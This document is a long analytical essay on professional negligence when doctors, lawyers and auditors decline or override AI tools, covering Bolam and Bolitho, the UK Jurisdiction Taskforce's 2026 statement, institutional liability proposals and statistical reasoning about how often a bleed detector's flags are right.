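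A responsible body need not be a majority. Suppose nine in ten radiologists now run a bleed detector, while the rest, at good hospitals, read unaided because they find false alarms distracting. Under a strict custom rule, a radiologist in the smaller group would struggle to defend herself unless her state accepted the practice of a respectable minority, but she still has a defence under Bolam. The House of Lords confirmed in the 1980s, in *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, that a judge may not find a doctor negligent just because the judge prefers one respectable body of opinion to another.

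*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added a limit. A doctor failed to attend a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, who suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage and later died. The doctor said that even if she had come, she would not have put a tube into his airway, and the experts disagreed about whether that decision would have been acceptable. The House of Lords found for the hospital. But Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a court must be satisfied that the experts' opinion has a logical basis. For an opinion about the risks and benefits of a practice to be reasonable, the experts must have weighed them. He also thought that a judge would very seldom be right to reject the views of a competent medical expert.

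Judges sometimes reject expert opinions that support a doctor, and one of the cases Berz cites is close to the radiologist's. In *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), a general practitioner visited a man who was still unwell about a week after falling and hitting his head, and did not send him back to hospital. The man had a bleed inside his skull, which left him disabled. An expert supported the doctor's decision, but the Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence. The chance of a bleed was small, but the possible harm was so serious that not sending him for further tests could not be logically defended. Berz reads the case as showing that courts will scrutinise doctors who do not use available diagnostic technology.

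The reasoning is much like Hand's. As Berz notes, Hand's formula is not part of English law, but English judges weigh the same factors without the algebra. Unlike Hand, they start from the profession's opinion and reject it only if the weighing behind it is unsound.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which Vos chairs, released its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* on 7 July 2026, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). The statement defines AI as "technology that is autonomous". It keeps the human standard for judging professionals and does not compare them with machines, although the taskforce lists Ryan Abbott, who proposed the "reasonable computer", among the experts it consulted.

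According to passages quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, a court would imagine a reasonable professional "of a comparable rank/specialism" and ask whether that person should have used AI for the task. The answer could therefore differ between a trainee covering a night shift and a consultant who reads brain scans all day. The court would consider any regulations or guidance from professional bodies, and expert evidence about what competent professionals in the field do.

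The test is whether the professional *should* have used AI, but the experts testify about what competent professionals actually do. If competent radiologists have been slow to adopt a very good tool, the two will differ, and supporters of the previous view will rely on the "should" while supporters of this one rely on the evidence. Several law firms' summaries state the test more narrowly, in a form closer to Bolam. Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that a professional could be liable where a competent member of the profession "would have" used AI.

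The radiologist example in paragraph 67 favours the patient about as much as it could. In Browne Jacobson's summary, the AI system is "extremely effective" at spotting cancer and could have been "procured" for a reasonable price. Few tools fit that description so well. Two of the three bleed detectors in the Stockholm comparison found fewer bleeds than the on-call radiologists did.

"Procured" is also an odd word for a radiologist, since NHS radiologists don't normally buy the software themselves. Berz reports that the NHS lists 29 compliance steps for deploying an AI system and regards 20 of them as legally necessary. A radiologist whose hospital never bought the tool has mostly been let down by her employer.

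A second example is an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for anomalies and fraud, even though the client has too many similar transactions for people to check one by one. Professional judgement is a weak defence here. The auditor can't claim to have judged the transactions better than the software would have, because nobody looked at most of them. A radiologist who reads every scan herself has a stronger defence, because she has at least done the task.

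Most of the statement's guidance for professionals is about using AI badly, and much of it helps a person who refuses to use it. Legal Futures reports that a professional should carry out due diligence on a system, make sure it has been tested enough for the task, and be able to explain in broad terms how it works. A professional who does not check the system's output is "likely to be found negligent", and checking may include looking for and dealing with errors and biases.

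A radiologist who can't find out how a detector performed on patients like hers has a respectable reason not to use it. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, which covers the January 2026 draft, reports that the taskforce recognised how hard such checks can be. The taskforce suggested that courts might sometimes accept a limit on what professionals can reasonably be expected to do, and at other times conclude that they should not have used AI at all.

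Requiring human oversight also protects some decisions to override the machine. A person who must check its output must be free to disagree with it, and will sometimes disagree wrongly. Clyde & Co concede that a duty to use AI may "sit uneasily" with human oversight when the system is more accurate than the clinician. They expect the Bolam test to remain central, with courts asking whether responsible colleagues would support what the clinician did and whether their reasons are logical.

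None of this binds a judge. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) quotes the statement's warning that it "is not intended to be legal advice" and that nobody should rely on it for a particular case. Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that his team had deliberately avoided giving an opinion on what the law should be. Judges may still follow the statement. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) expects this one to be persuasive too.

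### When a refusal stops being logical

Suppose a radiologist left a bleed detector off and missed a bleed, and three respected colleagues testify that they leave theirs off too. The Bolam test protects her unless the judge finds their reasons illogical.

If the tool was the worst of the three in the Stockholm comparison, the colleagues' reasons for declining it are easy to defend. That tool found far fewer bleeds than the on-call radiologists did and raised many false alarms. The colleagues could say that it might distract them from more bleeds than it caught. Even if they were mistaken, they would have weighed the right things.

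Refusing the best tool is harder to defend because it flagged most of the bleeds that the on-call radiologists had missed, and most of its flags were correct. If the colleagues say only that they have always read scans unaided, they have not weighed the tool's benefits and risks, and Marriott suggests that a judge could reject their evidence. Their evidence would be stronger if it showed that using the tool had not reduced missed bleeds at hospitals like theirs, or that its false alarms had led doctors to withhold t-PA from stroke patients who needed it.

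Berz wants a tool to pass three tests before a doctor has any duty to use it. Regulators must have approved it, because using an unapproved device is itself strong evidence of negligence. A body such as NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, must have endorsed it. And doctors must be able to learn what it is for, what data it was built on and where it performs badly. If a tool passes all three, Berz would expect doctors to use it, and anyone who didn't would have to explain why. Good explanations include that the tool was unavailable, that the patient fell outside the range it was designed for, or that the patient refused, but not "mere unease or anecdotal dissatisfaction".

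To meet that last condition, a department that intends to refuse a tool may need to test it first. Most of the radiologists in the teleradiology survey did not agree that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. Berz would call that complaint anecdotal if it is only an impression. It would be evidence if their department had logged every flag and counted the false ones, and a decision to switch the tool off would then be much easier to defend.

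For overrides, Berz also argues that a doctor has no duty to comply with a tool's recommendation unless the doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why the tool made it. A bleed detector might explain its flag by highlighting the part of the image that triggered it. The lack of an explanation is a good reason not to simply accept the tool's answer, but a poor reason to ignore it. In the invented hospital of the previous section, a disputed flag had about a 23% chance of being correct, whether or not anyone could explain it, so a responsible radiologist who knew that figure would look at the image again.

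She would also be wise to write down what she saw. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports the taskforce's suggestion that a court might treat a claimant's evidence generously if a professional should have recorded a decision about the reliability of an AI output but did not. The suggestion concerns proof of causation, but a note made at the time would also help her defend against an allegation of breach. Other radiologists can assess a reason such as "Streak from patient movement, no bleed". Without a note, her experts have to guess at her reasons before a judge who already knows that the patient had a bleed.

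The main objection to this approach is that the people whose conduct is in question also set the standard. If radiologists are slow to adopt a good tool, a radiologist who refuses it will have no trouble finding colleagues to support her. Bolitho is supposed to prevent that, but it rarely can if judges reject expert opinion as seldom as Lord Browne-Wilkinson thought they should. However, a judge with no medical training is poorly placed to tell whether a profession is needlessly slow to adopt the tool or has noticed something wrong with it.

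### Lawyers who don't use AI

Lawyers are in a slightly different position, because they can usually ask their clients. In the taskforce's third example, a solicitor in the Business and Property Courts, which hear large commercial disputes, never advises the client that it "may wish to consider" an AI-assisted tool for reviewing large volumes of documents. The solicitor's mistake is failing to raise the option. A solicitor who raised it, advised against it and followed the client's instructions would not have made that mistake, even if the software would have done a better job.

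Mentioning the tool takes one sentence in a letter, so it is hard to imagine a logical reason for leaving it out. Parties in those courts are already expected under the disclosure rules to discuss software-assisted review. Caroline Hearn, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Use of AI in litigation could itself become contentious, says expert*, thinks expectations could develop to the point where professionals face claims for failing to use AI in document review.

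Kennedys' *Are we moving towards a duty on clinicians to adopt artificial intelligence* suggests that doctors may one day have to tell patients about AI options for diagnosis and treatment. The idea comes from *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), in which the UK Supreme Court held that patients have a right to know about reasonable alternatives. But in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the court held that doctors need not mention an alternative they don't consider reasonable, provided that a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgement. The *Bolam* test would therefore also protect a doctor who didn't mention an AI tool because she had doubts about it that such a body shared.

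The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the association's model rules of professional conduct to generative AI. It does not require lawyers to use AI tools, but it accepts that they may eventually have to use them to perform some tasks competently. Until then, lawyers should know enough about the tools relevant to their work to make an informed professional judgement about whether to use them. A lawyer who rejects a research tool has therefore followed the advice only if they looked into it first. Bolitho requires something similar of experts. The opinion is advisory, though, and a lawyer who breaches an ethics rule is not automatically liable to the client.

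In 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released, an Ontario judge criticised a lawyer's failure to use AI. *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc.* was a claim about an injury on somebody's premises, and Justice Whitten had to decide how much of the winning side's legal costs the losing side should pay. He questioned the sum claimed for legal research and remarked that AI sources would have significantly reduced counsel's preparation time. He found that the losing side should not have to pay for work that took longer than necessary, but he did not find that the lawyer had been negligent or had got the law wrong.

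For lawyers, the first penalty for declining AI may be a smaller fee. Rose (2026), in *Law Society*, reports that the solicitors' professional body for England and Wales now tells lawyers who charge by time not to bill for the hours a task would have taken without AI. The guidance also says that firms may sometimes need a client's consent to use AI, so some refusals will be the client's choice. But a lawyer paid by the hour earns less by using a faster tool, so a court might reasonably want more than the lawyer's word that avoiding it was a matter of judgement.

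### No judgment against a refusal yet

No court appears to have held a professional negligent for declining to use AI, and Cass is the nearest thing to a precedent. The taskforce wrote that the law of negligence "does not appear to have been" applied to harms caused by AI failures, let alone to harms that AI might have prevented.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes negligence as deviation from customary care and reasons that failing to use AI is "not yet negligent" because using it is not yet customary. That conclusion follows under the strict custom rule, but not in an American state that has adopted the reasonable physician test, or in England, where a judge can reject a common practice that has no logical basis. Whether failing to use AI is negligent remains an open question in those places, and the first radiologist sued over it could lose.

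The same review cites a September 2026 article in which Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that list the use of AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, has also received referrals about doctors misusing AI. In the cases Sokol describes, the complaints are about how someone used an AI system, not about a doctor's failure to use one.

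## The view that the institution should answer, not the individual

Before a radiologist dismisses a bleed detector's flag, managers have already chosen the tool, set its sensitivity and decided how many scans one person reads in a night. They may or may not have counted its false alarms. On the third view, these choices matter more than the radiologist's, and the organisation that made them should answer for the harm.

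Whether radiologists have good reason to ignore a tool's flags depends heavily on which tool their hospital buys. In the Stockholm comparison, nearly half of the worst tool's flags were false, so radiologists who learned to ignore them would be reacting sensibly.

### Why negligence fits AI users badly

Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, argues that when people use AI tools, courts often have no good way to say what a careful person would have done.

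One reason is that people can't foresee many of the errors. Some AI systems copy a human ability, such as recognising a bus, and anyone watching can tell when they fail. Others look for patterns that people can't see. If such a system reports a rare disease that a doctor has missed, she has no principled way to decide whether to believe it, and even if she is certain it is wrong, she may be mistaken. Selbst concludes that reasonableness then depends on the earlier decision to use the tool. If that decision was sound, a court can't blame her for missing an error no human could have detected, unless it is willing to impose strict liability.

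Selbst is mainly concerned with people who follow a tool that turns out to be wrong, but the argument also bears on overrides. A doctor who cannot check a tool's finding may have little more reason to accept it than to reject it. The tool's record on similar patients would help her decide, and her hospital is much better placed than she is to collect it.

The argument protects the radiologist in the head-scan lawsuit less than it would protect a doctor who rejected a prediction about which drug would work, because the radiologist could look at the scan again. She was in the position Selbst describes only if the bleed was too faint for a second look to settle the matter.

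Whether a doctor can check a tool also depends on who chose it. Selbst describes a model trained on hospital records that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as at lower risk of death. The pattern was real, probably because people with asthma noticed breathing problems sooner and got emergency treatment, but acting on it would have been dangerous. The researchers spotted the mistake because they had built the model so that people could inspect its reasoning. A doctor using such a model might be negligent if she didn't override it, but with an opaque model she would not have known there was anything to override.

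Limited human attention is another problem. Software that warns of dangerous drug combinations often produces so many warnings that doctors stop reading them. Greenberg and Ridgely, whom Selbst quotes, point out that the same software records every alert a doctor ignored. Courts could demand extraordinary vigilance, which would lead fewer people to use these tools, or accept ordinary attention, which would leave more injured patients without compensation. Two Johns Hopkins researchers and a doctor, quoted by Healthcare Brew (2025), called it "an immense, almost superhuman, burden" to expect physicians to judge for themselves when to trust AI.

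The last difficulty Selbst raises is that the case for a tool is statistical, while negligence is about individuals. He imagines a hospital that misdiagnoses 100 patients in 1,000 cancer screenings, or 50 with AI. But machines and people make different mistakes, so most of those 50 would probably have been diagnosed correctly without the AI. A doctor who refuses the tool therefore harms 100 people and spares up to 50 others. Any of the 100 might sue her, while the people she spared won't know that the AI would have misdiagnosed them.

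Selbst would prefer that people who use AI keep their duty of care, and he is not really an advocate of blaming institutions. His main worry is that patients will go uncompensated. He thinks negligence law might still work if legislation required tools that people could inspect and understand. Otherwise, he suggests strict liability, broad insurance or regulation in advance, none of which requires anyone to have been at fault.

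### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a whole automated system fails, the nearest person working with it can take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

This view usually comes up in discussions of people who supervise a machine and fail to catch its mistake, rather than people who decline to use one. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives the example of an operator who is blamed for approving a triage category they had no means of checking. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a nurse who fails to notice that a chatbot has recommended the wrong medicine.

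But one of Elish's two main cases involves people refusing automation. In March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania jammed open and the reactor began to lose cooling water. Backup pumps started automatically. The operators thought there was too much water and switched the pumps off, which this report calls a takeover. More than a third of the uranium core melted. A prominent local journalist later said in a documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

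That is true but incomplete. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator tank. The automatic system received that reading, while the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The machine they rejected was safer because its designers had given it better information than the operators had. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut the reactor down to fix it.

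The moral crumple zone can cover a person who declines if somebody else created the conditions that made declining look sensible. The radiologist who overrode the flag is a weaker example than the operators because she had the scan in front of her. Her case would be stronger if the hospital had given her forty scans an hour and a tool that was wrong half the time. A radiologist who leaves a good detector off out of habit isn't in the crumple zone, because she has full control over the decision and isn't taking the blame for anybody else's failure.

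Elish writes about how the press and public assign blame, mostly in the United States, not about legal liability. She also says operators don't always become crumple zones. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the story became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and news reports blamed the computer.

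### Making the institution pay

Vicarious liability is the oldest way to make an institution pay, and it is settled law. An employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work, so a patient can claim against the hospital that employs the radiologist. But the patient must first show that the radiologist was negligent, so an individual is still found at fault even though the hospital pays. Mandagere notes that vicarious liability can't make anyone liable for the acts of an AI, because an AI is not a legal person.

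Vicarious liability does not normally cover independent contractors, such as an outside company that reads a hospital's night scans. A non-delegable duty can close that gap, because an organisation with such a duty remains liable if it hands the work to somebody else who does it carelessly. Clyde & Co report the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that an NHS trust has this duty when it uses AI to diagnose patients, and is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective. The trust has to choose appropriate tools and train its clinicians to use them. The taskforce's draft statement covered only vicarious liability, and Mills & Reeve count the discussion of non-delegable duties among the most important additions to the final version.

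A trust that pays damages for harm caused by a defective tool can try to recover the money from the developer, either under its contract or through a 1978 statute that lets people liable for the same damage claim contributions from each other. That won't help much when a radiologist wrongly overrides the tool, because the tool worked. The trust would usually bear the cost itself, which gives it a good reason to find out why its radiologists ignore correct warnings.

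Hospitals can also be negligent themselves. *Malpractice Claims Involving AI Tools Are Emerging* describes a study in which Neel Guha of Stanford and a colleague examined 51 malpractice cases where patients alleged physical injury from AI or other software. Most involved defective or malfunctioning software, and in some of those the hospital had failed to update it. A patient could similarly argue that a hospital had bought a poor detector or given its staff no time to check the flags.

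All these routes require that somebody was careless. If the radiologist had a good reason to dismiss the flag and the hospital had done its job, the patient gets nothing. Enterprise liability, in its strongest form, would fill this gap by making the organisation pay for the harm its activity causes, whether or not anyone was at fault. Neither England nor the United States has such a rule for medical AI. New Zealand reaches a similar result through public insurance, which compensates patients for treatment injuries without proof of fault. In return, patients generally can't sue.

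Fotheringham and Smith (2024), in *Accidental injustice*, propose that clinicians and AI developers share the risk, which they call risk pooling. They expect English courts to hold the clinician solely liable when a software defect harms a patient, because she is closest to the harm, and they think this is unacceptable. In their view, judges can't create risk pooling, so Parliament would have to legislate. They cite two British statutes as precedents. The Compensation Act 2006 covers workers who were negligently exposed to asbestos by several employers and developed mesothelioma, a cancer it causes. Each employer is liable for the whole loss and can recover shares from the others, so the worker doesn't have to prove whose asbestos caused the cancer. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer pays first when a self-driving car causes an accident.

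Both statutes are law, but risk pooling for medical AI is only a proposal. In the United States, *Medical malpractice liability in large language model artificial intelligence* also recommends that doctors and developers share liability. These proposals are designed for cases where someone uses AI and something goes wrong. A developer would object to sharing the cost when a doctor had overridden its tool's correct answer. The 2018 Act is similarly limited, because it applies only while the car is driving itself. A driver who chooses to steer is subject to ordinary negligence law.

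Responsibility may shift towards developers anyway as machines do more of the work. Pinsent Masons report the taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes on its own. A detector that only advises a radiologist still depends heavily on human input.

### Proposals to protect a justified refusal

Legislators could protect the person who declines for a good reason instead of changing who pays. One way is a safe harbour, a rule that exempts people from liability if they meet certain conditions. A safe harbour for overrides might protect a radiologist who wrote down at the time what she saw on the scan and why she disagreed with the flag.

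No such rule appears to be law anywhere. Murphy, a member of the US Congress, suggested a safe harbour for doctors and the AI products they use in a letter to the head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to *Who pays when AI steers your doctor wrong?*. It would have made following the AI's advice safer for doctors, but it would not have protected those who rejected that advice.

California came closer when its legislature passed AB 2575, which dealt with protection for clinicians who override decision-support software, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026. He signed another bill, AB 1979. Azra Bihorac writes in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that professional judgement stays with the clinician, but the protections for disagreeing with an algorithm did not become law. California's clinicians therefore remain responsible for their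 decisions without those protections.

U.S. Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* in October 2025. It would require healthcare employers to let professionals override an AI system when they judge this appropriate for the patient. Employers could not sack them, demote them, or give them a worse schedule or a bad performance review for doing so. Employers that broke these rules would face penalties of up to $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat offences. Senator Markey's office still describes the bill as introduced, not enacted.

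The bill would protect clinicians from their employers, but a radiologist who kept her job after an override could still lose a malpractice suit over it. It would stop employers from sharing data about an identifiable clinician's overrides, except in malpractice cases.

A safe harbour would also depend on the quality of the notes. If writing "artefact, no bleed" is enough to avoid liability, radiologists will soon enter the phrase routinely. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* suggests logs that record both the decision and what the operator could see when approving it. For a head scan, that might mean saving which images the radiologist opened and for how long. Such a log could show that she never took a second look, but it couldn't show how carefully she looked if she did.

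### Judging overrides together

Reviewing a clinician's overrides together would reveal more about her care than reading any single note. For example, suppose that two radiologists at the invented hospital used earlier for Hand's formula each read 10,000 scans, and that the tool flags 650 scans that each of them would have called clear. Of those flags, 150 are correct.

| | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
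|---|---|---|
| Flags sent for further checks | 0 | 400 |
| Flags dismissed | 650 | 250 |
| Bleeds among the dismissed flags | 150 | 2 |
| Share of dismissals that were wrong | 23% | 0.8% |

The first radiologist dismisses every flag without looking again, while the second takes another look each time. The risk in the second radiologist's dismissals is below 1%, the level at which skipping further checks was reasonable given the invented prices. But a patient harmed by either of them could bring the same evidence to court, that the flag was correct and the radiologist rejected it. Only the full record shows which radiologist was careless.

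The second radiologist's two patients still have brain damage, and under negligence law they would probably get nothing. The hospital could afford to pay them, because it saved $500,000 by not investigating the 250 dismissed flags, at $2,000 each, and the two missed bleeds did $400,000 of harm. A rule that judged the radiologist on her whole record and made the hospital compensate everyone harmed by a missed bleed would be fairer to both sides than a trial about one scan.

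Judging radiologists by their record of dismissed flags would work only if the hospital followed up those flags to learn which were correct. A radiologist who dismissed 25 flags a year would also need ten years to match the second radiologist's record. And a court might reasonably say that being right about 248 other patients does not answer this patient's claim.

No jurisdiction appears to judge liability this way. The nearest proposal is in the U.S. Senate bill, which would require employers to review feedback about AI outputs that clinicians often have to override. Reviewing the tool this way would help employers identify a bad one, but they couldn't use the review to distinguish between the two radiologists.

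### Whether people would still take care

If the hospital always pays, a radiologist at the end of a long shift has one less reason to look at a scan again. Selbst raises a similar objection to making manufacturers liable instead of users. He thinks people could then shed their duty of care by "buying a fancier computer".

Supporters of institutional liability can answer that a hospital that pays for its radiologists' mistakes will want to prevent them. It can retrain, supervise or dismiss a radiologist who ignores good warnings, and it sees far more of her work than a court will. Personal liability may add little when the employer already pays the damages.

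Licensing boards can also act against careless doctors. According to Law360, the federation of American state medical boards has adopted guidance under which a physician who fails to apply human judgement to an AI output violates a professional duty. This most obviously applies to a doctor who accepts whatever the machine reports, but a radiologist who dismisses every flag without reading it isn't applying judgement either. The guidance is harder to apply to a radiologist who never switches the tool on, because she has no output to judge.

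Relying on employers for discipline conflicts with stopping them from punishing overrides. Under the U.S. Senate bill, a hospital that gave the first radiologist a poor review for dismissing 650 flags might have to prove that she had not really exercised her judgement. Without that protection, a hospital could punish the second radiologist for being slow, or for disagreeing with an expensive new system. A workable law would have to let the hospital act on a bad record while stopping it from punishing disagreement itself, and the bill doesn't clearly separate the two.

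*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) notes that people often blame the human for a crash even when automation shared control. The manufacturer may well deserve some of that blame if its system handed over control too late. But when a private driver prefers to steer, no institution made that choice for them. Private drivers also have no employer to discipline them, so removing their personal liability would leave little besides traffic law, insurance premiums and conscience to make them careful.

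## Whether a machine that is safer on average is safer in the case at hand

People who call it careless to decline a safer machine rely on the machine's average record. Defenders of professional judgement answer that a doctor treats one patient at a time, and that an average may be a poor guide to that patient.

### The argument that better statistics do not create a duty

In 2019, Froomkin and colleagues predicted that malpractice law would require the use of machines in some fields once they were demonstrably better than human diagnosticians. Berz quotes this prediction in a 2024 Oxford Law Blogs post, *From Optional to Obligatory*, and argues against it for English law. Berz argues that a patient who proves only that a tool makes fewer errors than doctors has not proved that a doctor was negligent for not using it or for overruling it.

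Berz first points out that a doctor usually has figures from the developer's own tests, but there are no firm standards for the test data, and the patients in it may differ from the doctor's own. This worry is realistic. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could hardly have worked out these rates from seeing one alert at a time.

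A hospital can find out how a tool performs locally by running it on the hospital's own past cases, as researchers in Stockholm did with three bleed detectors. Not knowing is therefore a poor excuse after three years of using the tool, though it is a good one in the first month. The uncertainty also doesn't favour reading scans unaided, since a radiologist may not know her own error rate either.

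Berz also argues that the doctor must compare the tool with her own judgement, and a tool that beats the average doctor may not beat her. For example, *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a mammography system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. The other 39% would have gained nothing on average by letting it replace them.

When a tool assists a radiologist instead of replacing her, the useful comparison is between her reading the scan alone and reading it with the tool's result. A tool that is worse than she is at reading scans can still help if it catches some of what she misses and doesn't distract her too much.

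The last step is to apply a statistic about a group to an individual. In *XYZ Ltd v Schering Health Care Ltd* (2002), a case about whether contraceptive pills had caused cardiovascular injuries, the court considered whether the pills had doubled the risk. If a drug more than doubles a risk, more than half of the injuries among its users would not have happened without it, so it probably caused any particular injury. Berz notes that courts have also wanted other evidence, such as a plausible biological mechanism, and argues that a tool's accuracy figures need similar support.

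This is the weakest step, because *XYZ* was about causation. A court deciding causation asks what produced a particular injury, while a court deciding breach asks what a careful person would have done beforehand, knowing only the probabilities. In Marriott, the head-injury case, a small chance of a bleed was enough to make further tests necessary. Berz accepts that a tool's accuracy is relevant to the size of the risk, but treats it as only one factor a court must weigh.

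Berz's stronger objection, in the 2026 article, is that a tool can do better overall and still do worse for a particular group, such as patients with a rare condition or those who were scarce in its training data. A rule that doctors must always follow the tool would then sacrifice those patients to benefit the rest. A radiologist who knows that a tool performs badly on patients like hers has a good reason to distrust it. A general suspicion that AI is biased is a much weaker reason, because it applies equally to every patient and every tool.

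### How often a flag is right

A tool can be better than a radiologist and still be wrong about half the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose, as an invented example, 20 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed. The tool flags 95% of the bleeds (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 98% of the clear scans unflagged (its specificity). A radiologist working alone has the same specificity but finds only 85% of the bleeds.

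| | Tool alone | Radiologist alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds found, of 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Bleeds missed | 1 | 3 |
| False alarms, on 980 clear scans | about 20 | about 20 |

The tool raises about 39 flags, of which about 20 are wrong. Its false discovery rate, the share of its positive findings that are wrong, is therefore about 51%. There are 49 clear scans for every bleed, so even a 2% error rate on the clear ones produces as many flags as the bleeds do. In symbols, the chance that a flagged scan really shows a bleed is

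P(bleed | flag) = (0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.02) ≈ 0.49

If a trauma unit used the same tool and 200 of every 1,000 scans showed a bleed, the tool would raise 190 correct flags and 16 false ones, so 92% of its flags would be right. Doctors often overlook how much the share of correct flags depends on how common the condition is. Berz gives the example of a mammogram that detects 90% of cancers and gives a false positive for 9% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 9% of the positive results are correct, but a doctor may tell a woman who tests positive that her chance of having cancer is 90%.

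The tool is far more reliable when it clears a scan than when it flags one. Only one of the about 961 scans it leaves unflagged shows a bleed, so its false omission rate (the share of its negative findings that are wrong) is about 0.1%. A sensible radiologist would disagree with its flags much more often than with its negative findings.

A flag raises the chance of a bleed from 2% to 49%, so the fact that half the flags are wrong is a bad reason to ignore one. The chance is still substantial even if she has read the scan and found nothing. Suppose she would correctly clear all 20 of the falsely flagged scans, and the tool flags all three of the bleeds she misses. She then disputes 23 flags, and the tool is right about three of them, or 13%.

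That probably overrates the tool a little, because a bleed that is hard for a person to see may also be hard for software to detect. In the Stockholm comparison, the best tool flagged 90% of all bleeds but only 71% of those the on-call radiologists had missed. At that rate, it would flag about two of her three misses, and one in 11 disputed flags would be correct.

A 1-in-11 chance of a bleed is still ample reason for a second look, which takes a few minutes. At the prices used earlier for Hand's formula, it also justifies a follow-up.

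### Information that only the person has

One in 11 is an average over all the flags she disputes, and she may have information about this one. That information justifies skipping the follow-up only if it bears on the flagged spot and the tool has not already used it. An earlier scan that shows the same bright spot, unchanged for three years, is a very good reason to think the spot isn't fresh blood. A movement streak through the flagged area may also explain the flag.

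Under those assumptions, she could skip the follow-up if the chance of a bleed fell from one in 11 to below 1%. That would take evidence about ten times as common on falsely flagged scans as on scans with a real bleed. The unchanged spot would probably meet that test, but a slight blur elsewhere in the image would not. Information the tool lacks can also support its result. If the patient hit his head last week and the tool was given only the images, a doubtful flag deserves more weight.

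Her impression that the scan looks clear is not extra evidence, because the one-in-11 figure already accounts for her disagreement with the flag. Radiologists seem to find this hard to allow for. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes an experiment in which 227 radiologists estimated the probability of disease on 324 chest X-rays, with an AI prediction, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. In one version, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 under each condition.

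Agarwal and colleagues found that the AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. According to the summary in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, even though the AI was often more accurate than they were. They also did not account for how much its predictions overlapped with what they had seen themselves. Some of their disagreements with the AI therefore probably made the results worse.

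Real overrides are harder to judge. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists across 117,063 scans at an American health system that introduced a tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with the tool on 97% of the scans it cleared but only 84% of those it flagged, as we would expect if its flags are less reliable. They rejected 30% of flags in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned when the tool was right, or simply become less willing to overrule it.

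Some radiologists rejected half of the tool's flags while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, much of this variation probably came from the doctors rather than from information about particular patients. A rejection rate also doesn't measure how careful a radiologist was. Radiologists who rarely moved the cursor over the tool's alerts agreed with 81% of its flags, the same share as those who did so most often. The first group may have been ignoring the tool and the second checking it closely.

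Follow-up scans only partly settle whether the radiologist or the tool was right. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot but the tool had found none, and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, neither found a clot on 54% of the repeat scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or the clot may have cleared during treatment. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan.

### AI, clinicians and the two together

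The best evidence on clinicians who work with AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read each high-risk mammogram, and one radiologist read each of the others.

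*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports final results in which screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. An earlier analysis found that AI support raised the number of cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

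The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the reduction could be due to chance. But the trial met its aim of showing that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher. It tested one AI system in one country, and did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers found with AI would never have caused harm.

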